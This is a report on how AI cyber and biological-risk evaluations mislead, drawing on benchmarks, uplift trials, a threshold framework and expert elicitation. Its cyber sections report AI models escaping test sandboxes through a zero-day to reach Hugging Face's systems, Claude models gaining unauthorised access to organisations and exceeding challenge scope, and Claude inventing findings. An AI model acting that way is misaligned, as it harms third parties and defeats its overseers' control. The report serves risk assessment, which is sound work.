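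Other features of testing make models look weaker than they are. The most important is probably the budget, the number of tokens (units of text) a model can read and write during a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets than most benchmarks allow. Scores on cyber tests rose substantially, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, solving tasks they could not have solved with small ones. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish performance across a range of budgets. Readers could then use the results at small budgets to judge what a poorly funded criminal might do, and those at large budgets to judge what a state might do.

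ExploitGym's two-hour limit had a similar effect. Given six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits with no clear plateau, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 stalled within 30 minutes. Real attackers can also use several models. All the models together, including the longer runs, exploited 239 flaws, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours.

Most tests also give the model no human help. ExploitGym scores a half-built exploit as a failure, but Wang and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could finish it. Refusals also lower scores. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks even though the researchers had arranged for the safety filters to be off.

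We can't assume that these errors cancel out, because they matter for different attackers. A well-funded, experienced team can pay for long runs, help a model that gets stuck and hide its activity, so test scores probably understate what that team could do with the model. A novice can do little of this, and because the tests leave out defenders and everything that follows a break-in, the scores overstate the danger he poses.

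### HAWK, or capability with nothing to attack

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use digital signatures to check, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

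Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

The discovery showed much more skill than anything in a capture-the-flag contest, but no attacker could have used it because nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew HAWK the next day. If banks and browsers had already adopted it, the model would have been just as capable, but the discovery would have been extremely dangerous. By contrast, the puzzles in the RAND study took little skill by 2026 standards but resemble the neglected, unpatched systems that many organisations still run.

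### Attacks on real systems

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described growing evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations.

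The same report judged that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps, according to TechInformed, a business technology site. Two months later, Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32 steps. The judgement soon looked dated, though it may still hold on a strict reading, since three successes in ten on an undefended network is hardly reliable.

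Some of the most striking evidence about live systems comes from accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. The models used a zero-day to escape and then reached Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says Astra was not one of them. The company paused work in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, and later stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. It also acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of its stronger models, which uses computing power equal to roughly a fifth of the computing power being monitored.

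The incident prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, found in records that the first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. In these cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected, so Claude reached the internet without breaking out of anything.

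AISI had a related problem with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of a capture-the-flag challenge in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that the later Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

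These accidents make it hard to argue that high scores reflect only artificial targets. Hugging Face had not agreed to be tested, and nobody had deliberately made its systems vulnerable. But the incidents are weaker evidence of what criminals could do. An AI company supplied the models and computing power, and in the Anthropic and AISI cases the usual cyber safeguards were off. Nobody tried to collect a ransom or stay hidden for months afterwards.

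### October 2026

In late October 2026, so many serious flaws became public at once that people began to speak of "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight problems from about a week, including a batch of Linux flaws that someone had posted in the wrong group chat.

The best-known was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other website systems. The security company Wiz found them with the help of AI. News of the flaws leaked before fixes were ready, and PHP's maintainers scheduled an emergency release, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Fixes arrived on 21 October, but *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reported that attackers had already used the flaws. The attackers hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked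 to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) connects the attackers to China. The UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fixes.

GitLab, a system that organisations use to store and manage code, had a flaw of the maximum severity that had gone unnoticed since 2014. Alpine Linux, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, rebuilt its GitLab server after someone tried to break in. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project had upgraded GitLab, but that this alone did not fix the flaw, which was in a separate component called Ruby. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September attackers had begun exploiting a different GitLab flaw one day after it was disclosed.

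AI's role is clearest in the discovery of the PHP flaws, where defenders used it. The intruders may also have used AI, though a capable state-linked group might not have needed it. Either way, how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw matters a great deal. Suppose a flaw affects 100,000 servers and each week the owners fix half of those that remain. An attacker who takes four weeks to build an exploit will find about 6,000 servers still vulnerable, while one who takes a day will find about 90,000. A model can make that difference by speeding up the work of building the exploit, even if it discovers no new flaws.

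### Who gains more

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks defenders stand to gain more from these models than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled, well-funded attackers could already get into any organisation they wanted, so better tools change less for them. He also notes that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years without revolutionising crime, and that reports from AI companies and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre mostly describe AI helping attackers with familiar methods.

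Saxe concludes that companies should make strong cyber models widely available and monitor their use. He argues that restricting them achieves little because attackers can download open-weight models, remove the safety training and avoid monitoring. AISI has found some support for this argument. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautioned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

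Other security professionals are sceptical of the most extreme warnings. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who says that the largest models cannot copy themselves across the internet because they need machines that are practically supercomputers. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the takeover would work or how it would escape the police. These are good objections to predictions of a machine takeover, but they have little bearing on whether AI could help a ransomware gang attack twice as many hospitals.

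Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was firmly optimistic a few weeks before the October disclosures. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he judged to be about as capable, had been available to download for more than a month and little seemed to have changed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by this argument but is "nervous about it". He now thinks that "fine" understates an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it works with software, and he gives more credit to people who predicted instability without predicting collapse.

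Lambert has not adopted the opposing view, though. He interprets reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. He also cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit that could steal files. The exploit was only one stage of an attack, because an attacker would still have had to bring victims to a malicious website.

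The evidence for greater concern is strongest for the least skilled attackers. Saxe may be right that elite attackers gain little, but the RAND results suggest that people who could not attack anything in 2025 can now do so cheaply. His argument from the record is also weaker than it looks. Chatbots that write scam messages are a poor guide to agents that break into systems, and he was writing in July, less than three months after the first model completed AISI's range. Epoch AI expects that wide access to Mythos-level skills would force organisations to install fixes much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

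What happened in October supports part of each view. Defenders found the PHP flaws first, as Saxe would expect, but attackers still used them before the fixes arrived. Finding a flaw doesn't protect an organisation until it has installed the fix. A large technology company can use AI to do this immediately, but a small hospital may not know which of its machines are affected. The harm a model adds therefore depends partly on how quickly the slowest defenders can install fixes, which no test of the model can measure.

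## Biology tests and what making a weapon needs beyond them

All the evidence about biological risk comes from proxies. Cyber testers can have a model attack a real browser on a computer they own and see whether it breaks in, but biology testers can't let volunteers make and release a weapon. Real attacks are also so rare that counting them reveals little about any particular model.

Biology tests use exam questions or written plans instead of laboratory work, harmless organisms instead of dangerous ones, and paid volunteers instead of attackers. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), these substitutions make it hard to infer from strong test results how much a model would help someone with a months-long project. Anthropic also doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, and experts disagree about how much the work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn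 by doing and struggle to write down.

### Questions about laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to carry out and troubleshoot virology experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes it as a set of 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material.

To get a question right, a person or model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI or their colleagues. They scored 22.1%. Virologists can score this low even if they judge most statements correctly. For example, someone who judges each of five statements correctly three times out of four will get the whole question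 right only 24% of the time.

Models overtook the experts early and kept improving. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% in February 2026, and *Bio hazards*, a press article from the same year, puts the latest models at 55% to 61%. Anthropic now reports this score only to track the trend, because all the models it lists exceed the human baseline.

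Small differences in method can make these scores hard to compare. The Beam report covers only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. On that test, each expert answered only questions in their own field, while the model answered every question.

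Benchmarks also don't measure how well people can use a model. A model may answer a well-phrased technical question correctly, but a novice may not know what to ask. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 57 novices, who worked on eight sets of biology tasks for up to 13 hours each. Some had several leading models, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline.

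The models often did better alone than novices did using them. *Bio hazards* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on what appears to be the virology test, about half what the latest models scored alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best help the models could give. More practised users might gain more, so the study may understate what the models made possible.

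Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, did the study's written and multiple-choice tasks, and a few found some of the questions online. A more important limitation is that everything happened on a computer. As Scale AI's *LLM novice uplift* acknowledges, a user would still have to turn the knowledge into action.

### Experts questioning the model

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful the help was. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience tested Claude Opus 4 this way over three days, using versions with and without the usual refusals. They judged that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors that would stop many attackers.

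Specialists can notice things that a fixed set of questions would miss. Specialists who worked with Opus 4.6 on new kinds of biological threat found it good at summarising research and producing many ideas quickly. It was also sycophantic, made up citations and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. A novice might spend a month on a bad idea that a specialist would reject.

Red-teaming has no control group, so nobody can tell how much the specialists would have achieved with a search engine. The verdict may also rest on very few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a more recent Anthropic assessment, objects that the assessment's human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With panels that small, replacing one cautious expert with a confident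 one could change the result.

### Planning on paper

Planning trials add the missing control group. Some participants use a model to write a plan for making or acquiring a weapon, others write one without a model, and specialists grade the plans.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial from January 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which compares past trials, reports that RAND also found no significant benefit, using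 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023.

Anthropic found a much larger effect with later models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial and credits only one of seven developers with running one of this kind. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the results. The group with only the internet averaged 25%. The group using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The group using Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, averaged 42%.

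Anthropic set its threshold for this trial at 70%, which is 2.8 times the control score. The company reports the Opus 4 score with a margin of plus or minus 13 points, so the trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. A plan can earn most of the marks and still be useless if one of its mistakes would make the whole project fail.

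Anthropic has run similar trials, asking experts with doctorates to work out a detailed protocol for a difficult virus. Anterola and colleagues report that the ratio rose from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had registered in advance. Opus 4.6, though newer, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. No other company runs these trials, and outsiders cannot replicate them.

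A ratio is an awkward measure here because it depends heavily on the control group's score. If experts with only the internet score 50%, a model can at most double their score, because a perfect score is 100%. In a later trial reported with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. That ratio is lower than for Opus 4.5, but the score with AI leaves less room for error in the plan. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

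### An attempt to define "material uplift"

Company policies use loose words, such as "material" and "reliably" in Amazon's own threshold. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, try to replace these words with criteria that testers set before they collect any data.

Their framework defines a non-expert in biology as someone who has passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but has no degree in one. This excludes complete beginners, who could not act on the advice, and trained people, who may not need it.

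Uplift counts as material only if it is statistically significant and is at least a tenth of the range of some measure of a plan's quality. It must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use the model to improve a plan they wrote without it.

To judge reliability, specialists estimate the chance that the model-assisted plans would deliver a weapon and cause mass casualties. Those estimates must exceed thresholds based on how often real plots got that far. The model's advice must also reach expert level in at least 10% of sampled conversations, and more than 70% of the plans must involve some scientific or technical instruction from the model. A model exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets all the criteria.

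Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, in scenarios covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each participant played an attacker with a set budget. In the biological scenario, the budget was $7,500 and the goal was to cause at least 100 serious infections. Participants had six hours to write a plan, and some returned for four more hours to revise it with the model. The specialists who graded the plans did not know which had involved AI.

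| Type of weapon | Conversations at expert level | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

The model met all the criteria only for radiological weapons. In biology, it gave expert-level advice often enough to meet that criterion, but people using the model did not write materially better plans than people using a search engine.

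This improves on "significant" and "meaningful", mainly because an outsider can see where judgement came in. One such judgement is the rule about a tenth of the range. On a probability scale from 0% to 100%, it requires a rise of ten percentage points. A model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 8% would therefore not provide material uplift on that measure, even though it made the attack eight times as likely to succeed.

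The reliability thresholds are based on little historical data. Of the 89 biological plots in the database that Gupta and colleagues used, 23 led to the use of an agent, which gives the 26% threshold. None caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the other threshold on four plots that caused at least ten. For radiological weapons, 3 of 42 plots led to use, so the threshold is only 7%. A plan with a 23% chance of delivery therefore counts as reliable if the weapon is radiological but not if it is biological, even though a contagious disease could do far more damage.

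The graders also disagreed. Technical specialists put the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure. The average, 11%, would have been well over the 4% threshold. Both ways of combining the opinions are reasonable, and the choice between them decided whether the model met that criterion. It did not change the overall verdict on biology, because the plans also fell short on delivery and material uplift.

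Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimates of success are informed guesses, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the 10% and 70% cut-offs for the advice in discussion with the specialists, and they expect testers to revise the numbers as models improve.

### Novices in a laboratory

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests showed little either way. The most sceptical objections concerned physical obstacles, and Epoch AI thought answering them would probably require trials in which people did physical work.

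Such trials are slow and difficult to run. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, report a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory were asked to make harmless bacteria produce a particular molecule, five with an AI model and five with only the internet. The AI group tended to do better, but with five people in each group, one person's unusually good performance could have produced the difference.

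Active Site, a Massachusetts nonprofit, ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

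Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught participants how to use the laboratory or gave them instructions for the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

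The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three of these core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to be evidence of an effect in either direction.

The AI group did have a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. This difference was significant, but the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so the result deserves some caution. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

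Many participants got part of the way through a task without finishing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

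The trial was imprecise because the core tasks were harder than expected and few participants completed them. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so, and outside forecasters had also been too optimistic. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some of the difficulty came from the models, which gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Some of the difficulty also came from the users. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells is often the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more heavily did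 no better at growing cells, so more use would not obviously have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Two readings of one trial

Sceptics can point out that, on the main outcome, models that outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions did not help novices complete the work. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed, even though they had a free laboratory and the models ran without safety classifiers.

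People who are more worried can cite the low statistical power, the positive estimate for individual tasks and the progress through the steps. They can also argue that eight weeks is short, since Anthropic assumed an attacker with up to a year when it set its 2025 threshold. Someone who has completed more of the steps after two months may be closer to succeeding after twelve.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at this work within two months, but it is weak evidence about rare successes, which matter most for a catastrophe. If AI raised the share of novices who could complete the work from 5% to 8%, a trial of this size would probably not detect the change, even though the number of capable novices would rise by more than half.

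In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" but that the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic did not name the trial, but it very probably meant this one. Its post appeared six days after the paper, whose acknowledgments include four Anthropic employees who helped with design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, was one of the funders.

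The complaint about timing also applies. Participants began with models such as Opus 4 and o3. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the end of the trial, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the paper came out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. We can infer very little about the models of December 2026 from a null result from the summer of 2025.

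### How much depends on skilled hands

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, is one of the main proponents of the view that a lack of knowledge is not usually what stops people from making biological weapons. The podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, covers her work on states and terrorists that tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction. She stresses their trouble with tacit knowledge and with running an organisation that could do the work.

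Tacit knowledge is partly physical. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that delicate laboratory procedures require muscle memory and sensory memory, which people get from a mentor at the bench, not from text. Similarly, a bread recipe can tell a baker to stop kneading when the dough feels elastic, but the baker needs to have felt elastic dough before.

A separate and perhaps stronger argument concerns organisation. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments underestimate how hard it is to integrate the stages of development and to build a group that lasts long enough to complete them. Someone might carry out each stage competently and still fail because the product of one stage was unsuitable for the next.

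The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its 1995 sarin attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people, which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point considers a small number given those resources. Similarly, none of the 89 biological plots that Gupta and colleagues counted caused as many as 100 casualties.

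In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overrated and that safety assessments relying on it create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They use these cases to list the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put those elements into words.

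They then talked with three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. Harvard's Belfer Center takes a similar view of the near future. One of the risks it lists is that models will substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

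The historical cases are weak evidence for either side. Aum's sarin and the Norwegian's explosive were both chemical, not biological. The Norwegian was also chosen as an example because he succeeded. A fair comparison would include people who followed similar instructions and failed, but few of them leave a record. In the conversations with models, Brent and McKelvey could recognise accurate guidance, but no novice tried to follow it in a lab.

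Active Site's trial offers better evidence, and it does not fit the simple version of either position. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. This supports Brent and McKelvey on one point, since people seem able to learn at least some tacit knowledge from a video. The models failed most clearly at assembling DNA because they gave wrong information, which better models can correct even if users gain no manual skill.

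But the trial barely tested the obstacles that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. Active Site supplied the laboratory, the materials and the pay, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. They did not have to buy anything suspicious, keep a secret or work with people they distrusted. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) had already called for assessments of the whole chain of development, including access to materials and facilities, instead of tests of a model's biological abilities alone. Nobody has yet found a safe way to assess the whole chain with real people beyond asking them to write a plan.

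How much AI helps may also depend on who the attacker is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out such an attack rarely have the expertise, and that AI could narrow that gap. Most of the trials test whether AI helps novices, who have the most to learn. A disgruntled biology graduate already knows how to handle cells, can spot a wrong answer and may have access to a laboratory. A reader commenting on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the Active Site trial, suggested that randomly assigning about 100 experts would be enough to measure how much AI helps them. No laboratory trial of that kind seems to have been published.

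## How expert judgement enters and how far experts agree

People decide what to test, what score should cause alarm, and what that score implies about attackers nobody has observed. Two careful teams could therefore run the same experiment and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Where judgement replaces measurement

Testers start by choosing a threat model, which limits what they can find. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. He chose them partly because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. This leaves out states and any well-funded group that might spread anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on total biological risk.

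Someone must also set the threshold. In Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4, it was 2.8 times the control group's score, but *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a threshold of five times for the same model. The post also repeats Epoch AI's complaint that the origin of these numbers is unclear. The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125%.

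Open-ended answers need graders. A model would meet one of Righetti's proposed thresholds if it helped science graduates write an attack plan that a panel rates 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". In an earlier study that used the same scale, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5. Few published evaluations seem to report how closely their graders agreed. One exception is Gupta and colleagues, whose technical and security specialists differed more than sevenfold on how likely the same biological plans were to cause mass casualties.

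Testers also decide when they have tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. On AISI's simulated company network, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a tester who could afford more tokens might have reported that the model was more dangerous.

Results can also conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 beat human virologists on troubleshooting questions but was slightly less helpful than an older model in a planning trial. Anthropic had no formula for combining those findings.

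The largest extrapolation is from test participants to real attackers. Righetti had to guess how much AI would change the number of people who attempt an attack. For science graduates, he doubled the rate of attempts from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year, reasoning that better odds of success might tempt more people. Someone else could reasonably have left the rate alone or raised it tenfold, and no safe experiment would show who was right.

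### Structured ways of asking

Structured expert elicitation turns experts' guesses into numbers with a documented origin. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Keeping the answers anonymous makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group by reputation alone. But Delphi can also push experts towards agreement without bringing them closer to the truth. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, criticises the method for trying to eliminate uncertainty this way.

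The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi process that does not require agreement. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study each question alone and answer it privately in four parts, which Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, set out as follows:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
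3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

One suggested practice question for the experts is tomorrow's noon temperature. After each expert gives a first private estimate, a facilitator shows them one another's answers. They discuss their evidence and clear up any misunderstandings of the question, and each then gives a second private estimate. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, often by averaging them.

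Before combining the experts' ranges, the analyst converts them to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 10 and she is 60% confident that the true value lies between 7 and 16. To get an 80% range, the analyst moves each end a third further from 10, giving 6 to 18.

The classical model, developed by the statistician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who have shown good judgement. Besides the real questions, experts answer calibration questions from their field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, explains that the analyst scores experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Experts are accurate if their ranges contain the true value about as often as they should, and informative if those ranges are also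 narrow. Scoring informativeness prevents experts from earning a high weight by always giving very wide ranges.

### How well these methods work

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA by recruiting 76 people to answer questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish divers would count at one site, and later comparing their answers with the measurements. In the first round, the ranges people gave should have contained the true value 80% of the time but did so only 69% of the time, so people were overconfident even with a method designed to prevent it.

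The typical group's error was about a quarter smaller than the typical individual's, on a measure that compares estimates by ratio. Discussion also caught some plain mistakes. One participant corrected an estimate of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14.

Participants' years of experience and self-rated expertise had no important correlation with their accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not the ones their peers had recommended. A company that picks three eminent specialists to grade a model therefore has little reason to think they are the best judges.

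*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 calibration questions. The baseline combined the experts' middle estimates and ignored their uncertainty ranges. Combining the full ranges with equal weights improved on this by 46%, and giving more weight to better performers raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, which is much easier than finding good calibration questions.

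Adding experts doesn't always improve a combined forecast. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that a few are extremely large. The average of such forecasts may never stabilise, however many experts take part. If nine experts expect 100 attacks and a tenth expects a million, the average is about 100,000. The median is 100 whatever the tenth expert forecasts, so it leaves out anything that only that expert might know.

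It is also unclear how well this record carries over to catastrophic risk. The reef forecasters could learn the answers within months. But if the annual risk of a man-made epidemic were 1.5%, there would still be an 86% chance of having none in ten years, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against a forecaster's 1.5% estimate.

### The 2025 survey on biological risk

The largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

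Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised this estimate for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, along with various safeguards.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
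| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

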